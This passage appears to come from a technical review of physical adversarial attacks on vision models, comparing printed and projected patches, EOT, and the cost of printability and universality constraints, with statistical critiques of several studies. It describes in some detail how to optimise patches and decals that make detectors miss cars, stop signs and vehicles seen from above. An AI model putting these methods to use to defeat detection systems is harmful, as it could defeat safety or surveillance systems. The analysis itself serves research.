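Covering part of the scene with the unaltered picture, a control of the same size as the patch, had little effect. At a budget of 8 grey levels, false boxes on the background rose from 15 to 110 and missed objects from 306 to 436, so both contributed to the fall in average precision. A patch optimised without the simulator, with no limit on how much it could alter the picture, did less damage than one optimised through the simulator and limited to 2 grey levels. The scenes were still images, so the test does not show whether a patch would keep working as the camera moved.

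Phute and colleagues object that this approach restricts the attacker to shapes that can be approximated in two dimensions. They avoid this limit by pairing Unreal with Mitsuba.

### Learning the pattern on the object

Printing a new page for every step is slow, but a projector can change a pattern immediately. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) project a patch onto an object, photograph the scene, update the patch with an existing attack, and repeat. The final patch is also projected, so it doesn't need to be robust to printing.

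The first experiment measured how much printing weakens adversarial patches. Detectors recognised five unaltered objects with an average confidence of 0.97. Optimised patches lowered this to 0.66 when pasted into the image, but only to 0.90 when printed on an industrial machine that costs about $35,000. On average, 99.34% of pixels differed between the pasted and printed patches. Between two photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, 78.26% of pixels differed. These percentages include changes of a single grey level, which ordinary sensor noise produces, so they show that differences are widespread but not that they are large enough to matter.

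The main tests used small objects in a laboratory, including a car 33 cm long. The table gives YOLOv3's detection confidence for each object. The last column gives the higher of the scores from the camera's two lenses, which view the object from slightly different positions.

| Object | Printed patch, one lens | Projected patch, one lens | Projected patch, two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 0.13 |
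| Car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The projected patches were much stronger than the printed ones, but projection adds light to the scene as well as a pattern, and the projected patches changed the picture about four times as much in $L_2$ norm. Biton and colleagues report no test with a random projected pattern, or with a digitally optimised patch shown through the projector, so the benefit of learning in the physical scene remains uncertain. The higher scores with two lenses suggest that the patterns depended on the exact view.

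In 81 further runs on the car, they varied the projector, room light, distance and angle. Only distance had a statistically significant effect. The median fall in confidence was 0.65% at 0.5 m, 15.91% at 1 m and 76.53% at 1.5 m. Beyond 1.5 m the detector missed the car even without a patch, so the attack worked best where detection was already close to failing. The effect also varied with surface colour, as confidence fell to zero on white, light grey and yellow cups but by only 44.76% on a blue one.

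Outdoors, confidence fell from 0.95 to 0 for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign, fluctuating widely as it fell. The method requires a stationary object with a suitable surface and a clear line of sight, and the projected light is easy to notice.

### Measurement compared with EOT

Each real photograph includes the effects of the printer's gamut, the lens blur and the camera's processing, so nobody has to model them. It is in effect a sample from the true distribution of transformations, restricted to one setup. EOT samples from a distribution the attacker invented, but its samples can cover many viewpoints and devices. Xu and colleagues achieved small budgets, but their perturbations had to work from only one position, so their results do not show that measurement is more efficient than EOT. The projected patches, which also relied on measurement, made larger changes than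 printed ones.

Physical trials are also slow. Yuan and Zhang's EOT attack uses up to 40,000 simulated draws from each starting point. At one minute per printout and photograph, 40,000 real trials would take four weeks without a break. Xu and colleagues needed only 13 printouts for each iterative attack, but covering several viewpoints would require more photographs at every step. They leave combining their method with EOT to future work.

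Little is known about how much such patterns depend on one particular device. Jan and colleagues' attack still worked after a change of phone or printer, but it also used EOT. Xu and colleagues tested their printed images only with the printer and phone used in the optimisation.

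## What physical robustness costs in attack strength

A perturbation that survives printing, distance and changes of view usually has drawbacks compared with one computed for a single digital image. It may be larger or more visible, succeed less often, or cause a wrong answer other than the one the attacker chose. Producing it also takes more computation, and sometimes physical measurements.

Brown and colleagues found that a patch has to be much larger to produce a chosen class in any scene and at any position than to cause some error in one image at a known position. As an extreme case of the easier task, they cite an attack that fooled a classifier on most 32-by-32-pixel images by changing a single pixel.

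An attack often stops producing the attacker's chosen class before it stops causing errors altogether. When the classifier did not call the 3D-printed baseball "espresso", it usually still gave a wrong label. In the reconstructed scenes of Yuan and Zhang, untargeted attacks worked over a broader range of views than targeted ones, although the two were scored differently. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they enlarged a patch meant to redirect a robot. When the patch covered about 1.9% of the image, the robot mostly followed its real instructions. At 2.6% it stayed nearly still, and only larger patches steered it towards the attacker's goal. *The Outline of Deception* uses an untargeted attack because it leaves the optimiser more freedom.

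The same paper uses only four random transformations per step, because more would improve robustness but increase computation proportionally. Extra computation can also stop improving the attack. Liu and colleagues combine the gradients of four detectors separately within each small square of a vehicle's texture. Shrinking the squares from 128 texels across to 16 raised the success rate against those detectors from 66.45% to 76.81%, while the time per step rose from 1.29 to 1.89 seconds. With squares 8 texels across, each step took 5.23 seconds and the success rate was 76.55%.

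Measurements mainly cost time and materials, such as the 13 printouts that Xu and colleagues needed for each iterative attack.

### Wider distributions and larger perturbations

Athalye and colleagues observed in 2018 that a wider transformation distribution generally requires a larger perturbation. In their example, an image that only has to survive rotation by up to 30 degrees needs less change than one that must also survive shifting and rescaling. They give no measurements for that example, but in their two main experiments the average distance per pixel in CIELAB was $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$ for flat images and $5.9 \times 10^{-3}$ for simulated solid objects, about 105 times as much. Even with the larger change, adversariality was lower for the solid objects.

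The factor of 105 is only a rough guide to the effect of widening the distribution. The solid objects had to work from every side, but their simulated test left out the noise and brightness changes that the flat images had to survive, so neither distribution contains the other. The starting points also differed, since the flat images began as ordinary photographs and the solid objects were shown on plain backgrounds.

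The team also fixed the weight $\lambda$ on visible change for the flat images but chose it separately for each solid object. According to the paper, they kept the smallest value that still gave over 90% adversariality. Of the values that met this threshold, the smallest would permit the most visible change, so some of the extra distance may have been unnecessary.

If a perturbation must succeed under every transformation, widening the range cannot make the task easier, because any perturbation that works over the wider range also works over the narrower one. Average success, however, can rise when the range widens. If a pattern succeeds in 80% of distant views and the attacker adds an equal number of close-up views in which it always succeeds, average success rises to 90% without any change to the pattern.

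### The shrinking-space argument

A common argument holds that any physical constraint must weaken an attack. Constraints shrink the set of permitted patterns, and a smaller set cannot contain a better optimum than the larger set around it. With $A$ for all patterns, $B$ for those that meet the constraint, and $F$ for the score that the attacker maximises during optimisation,

$$\max_{p \in B} F(p) \le \max_{p \in A} F(p)$$

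This inequality always holds, but it concerns only the best possible patterns and only the training score. A real optimiser may not find the best pattern in either set. The attacker also cares about a different score $G$, such as success on unseen images, on other models or in photographs. If the optimiser finds $p_A$ without the constraint and $p_B$ with it, then

$$G(p_B) - G(p_A) = \big[F(p_B) - F(p_A)\big] + \big[(F-G)(p_A) - (F-G)(p_B)\big]$$

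The left bracket is the change in the training score, which cannot be positive if the optimiser works perfectly. The right bracket is how much the constraint reduces the drop between training and use. Suppose a free pattern succeeds 90% of the time in training and 50% in photographs, and a constrained one 75% and 60%. The constraint lowers training success by 15 points but shrinks the drop from 40 points to 15, so the constrained pattern does 10 points better in photographs.

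This is most likely when the constraint forbids features that the imaging chain would destroy anyway, such as detail too fine for the camera to record. A constraint that removes features the camera records well brings no offsetting benefit.

### Pricing one constraint at a time

The vehicle camouflage of Liu and colleagues is a clear case where constraints helped. They removed parts of the attack one at a time and tested each version in the CARLA simulator, at locations the optimisation had not used. The table shows the success rates.

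| Version | Detectors used in the optimisation | Convolutional detectors | Transformer detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 76.81% | 82.08% | 79.99% |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 63.67% | 67.90% | 66.45% |
| Without protection for hidden texels | 66.56% | 73.56% | 70.33% |
| Without random gaps in the texture | 69.97% | 75.85% | 73.42% |

The smoothness penalty added about 13 to 14 points in every column, including on the detectors whose gradients the attack used. Blanking out random blocks of the texture during optimisation also helped, probably because it stopped the attack from relying on a few small areas.

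The third row shows that the strength an attack loses to a constraint can depend on how it applies that constraint. The smoothness penalty acts on the whole texture, while the detectors' gradients reach only the side of the car in view. Unless the attack blocks updates to texels the camera cannot see, as the full version does, the penalty keeps smoothing the hidden side and gradually erases useful detail there. The study gives one figure for each version and no spread between runs, but the differences are large and consistent.

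*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* found that patches performed poorly when limited to fewer than about 1,000 superpixels, or areas of a single colour. Performance improved sharply at around 1,000 and then stayed roughly level up to 4,000. Two superpixel patches optimised against YOLOv2 also beat the surveillance patch by Thys and colleagues on six of seven other detectors, all except YOLOv5s.

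However, the two superpixel patches came from a sweep of up to 216 combinations of settings, while the comparison used a single older patch. Some of the superpixel patches' advantage may come from being chosen from more candidates. The transfer results were digital, and when the researchers tried the patches physically on other models, the results were too weak to report.

The same study retrained the older design without its printability penalty and got a weaker attack. The detector's average precision was 44.60% against the retrained patch, compared with 24.97% against the original. Different teams made the two patches, so the penalty may not explain the roughly 20-point difference.

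Other constraints seem to barely weaken the attack. Yuan and Zhang varied the weight on the non-printability score from 0 to 0.5 and found similar success across distances and angles. A penalty on the patch's $L_2$ size also made little difference to success, though it changed the patch's appearance. Their patches went into reconstructed scenes without being printed, so the experiment could show whether favouring printable colours weakens the attack, but not the main benefit, which is that a printer can reproduce those colours more accurately.

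Physical comparisons are rarer and smaller. Huang and colleagues found that a smoother, more natural-looking patch redirected a real robot in 17 of 50 trials, compared with 19 of 50 for a patch with unconstrained pixels, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best choice can also change between digital and physical tests. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, strips around a vehicle worked best in digital tests, but a patch on the roof did better in real scenes because it stayed visible.

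A poorly chosen optimisation method can make a physical constraint seem to weaken an attack more than it does. When Shrestha and colleagues optimised a printable decal directly against the segmentation model UPerNet-Swin-T, the loss rose instead of falling, and the decal succeeded on only 0.5% of eligible vehicles, compared with 0.3% for an unoptimised decal. They then changed the loss so that confidently recognised pixels still gave a useful gradient, and let the optimiser adjust a score for each ink in each region. With the same physical constraints, success rose to 5.9%. After the first run alone, a researcher might have concluded that the constraints or the model's design made an attack impossible.

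### From free pixels to a printable decal

Shrestha and colleagues also arranged their constraints in five levels. The loosest allows any pixels, and the other four add, in turn, a limit on fine detail, anchored total variation, a restricted palette and the reference design. The table compares the loosest and tightest levels on the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, for decals of two sizes.

| Decal | Constraints | Adjustable values | Steps | Success |
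|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | None | 196,608 | 3,000 | 4.2% |
| | All four | 378 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 2.0 m | None | 196,608 | 3,000 | 55.5% |
| | All four | 1,386 | 6,000 | 22.3% |

The 1.2 m pair is matched in decal size, number of steps, batch size and training images, so the constraints explain the fall. They removed almost all of the effect, which was already small without them.

The constrained 2.0 m decal had twice as many optimisation steps as the free one and used larger regions of uniform colour, so the constraints were not the only difference between them. It still reached less than half the free decal's success rate, so the constraints clearly weakened the attack, but it is unclear by how much. Both rates cover only views from almost directly overhead, where the decals work best, so they are not comparable with the rates for the smaller decals.

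Over the full range of views, a 2.0 m decal with free pixels succeeded 26.5% of the time and the printable one 12.7%. The estimated loss in attack strength depends on which control of the same size is subtracted. An unoptimised version of the reference design succeeded 0.1% of the time, and subtracting that leaves 26.4 and 12.6 points, a loss of about half. A plain grey square succeeded 8.2% of the time, and subtracting that leaves 18.3 and 4.5 points, a loss of about three quarters. The free decal also skipped the simulated printing, so both estimates include the strength lost in making the printable decal survive it.

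### One frame or every vehicle

To find out what limited the printable decal, Shrestha and colleagues chose 24 overhead images of two pickups and optimised a separate patch for each. These single-frame patches used the same loss, size and roof position as the universal ones, which had to work on every vehicle. The table also shows how many of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch the model stopped recognising.

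| Patch | Successes out of 24 | Success rate | Vehicle pixels lost outside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable | 10 | 41.7% | 3.0% |
| Universal, free pixels | 14 | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| Single frame, printable | 24 | 100% | 26.2% |
| Single frame, free pixels | 24 | 100% | 47.0% |

Requiring printability lowered the success rate of universal patches by 17 points. Single-frame patches succeeded 100% of the time with or without it, so any difference in their strength is visible only in the last column. Printability roughly halved the loss of vehicle pixels for both kinds of patch. Requiring universality reduced that loss by a factor of seven for patches with free pixels and nearly nine for printable ones. Universality therefore weakened the attack more than printability did on both measures.

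A linear model suggests why. Suppose each of $n$ images has a gradient of length 1, any two gradients have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, and the total size of the perturbation is limited. A pattern made for one image follows that image's gradient exactly. The best universal pattern follows the average gradient, and its average gain, as a share of the single-image gain, is

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

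With the study's 855 training images and a similarity of 0.02, the universal pattern keeps only 15% of the gain. A printability constraint instead removes some directions from every gradient. If the permitted patterns retain a quarter of each gradient's squared length, half of the gain remains. The similarity and the quarter are invented values, but they show how disagreement between images can reduce the gain more than a drastic restriction on colours and detail.

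Overfitting to the training vehicles does not explain the universal patches' weakness. In a shorter run, even on its training images, a universal free patch removed only 3.3% of the vehicle pixels outside its own area, compared with 2.2% on new images.

The word "universality" covers several requirements in this comparison. The single-frame patches did not have to survive random transformations or simulated printing, and the researchers tested each patch on the exact image used to optimise it. They describe the results as an upper bound on what the loss can achieve. The comparison also used only one model and two similar vehicles. Still, it shows that pictures of single-frame attacks, in which most of a vehicle disappears, are a misleading guide to what a reusable decal can do.

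### No successes in 21 photographs

Finally, Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal they had designed using their printer's measured colours and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. They photographed each vehicle with and without the decal, from the same position and in the same light. A small model photographed from a proportionally smaller distance fills as much of the picture as a full-size vehicle, so they could convert each camera distance to an equivalent altitude. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 fell within the range of altitudes they had simulated. The detector, RetinaNet, found the vehicle in every photograph in those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

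Zero successes do not show that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no success in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$(1-p_{max})^n = \alpha \quad \Rightarrow \quad p_{max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

With $n = 21$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is 13.3%. Any higher rate would produce 21 failures in a row less than 5% of the time. The simulated rate for views from nearly overhead was 12.1%, just below the bound. A decal with that true rate would fail 21 times in a row about 6.7% of the time, so the result is compatible with either a complete loss of effect in printing or no loss at all.

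The real uncertainty is greater, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. If photographs from the same pose always gave the same result, there would be seven independent trials and the bound would rise to 34.8%. At a true rate of 12.1%, seven failures in a row would occur about 41% of the time.

The only success came from one of the three excluded pairs, which the researchers photographed from a lower equivalent altitude than any in the simulation. That fits the simulated results for SegFormer-B0, where the success rate fell from 69.1% at 19–30 m to 3.6% at 50–63 m. One success in so few photographs is not enough to estimate a success rate.

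The choice of model also limited the test. In simulation, the decal had defeated RetinaNet only slightly more often than an unoptimised one, so the pattern added little. The attack was stronger against segmentation models, but SegFormer-B0 outlined the bare model vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs, too few for a test. The physical experiment also had no unoptimised decal for comparison, so even several successes would not have shown that the pattern caused them.

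Shrestha and colleagues estimate that it would take about 100 eligible pairs at a fixed geometry to distinguish a success rate of 12.1% from zero. At that rate, about 12 of 100 independent pairs would succeed, whereas 100 failures would reduce the upper bound on the rate to 3.0%.
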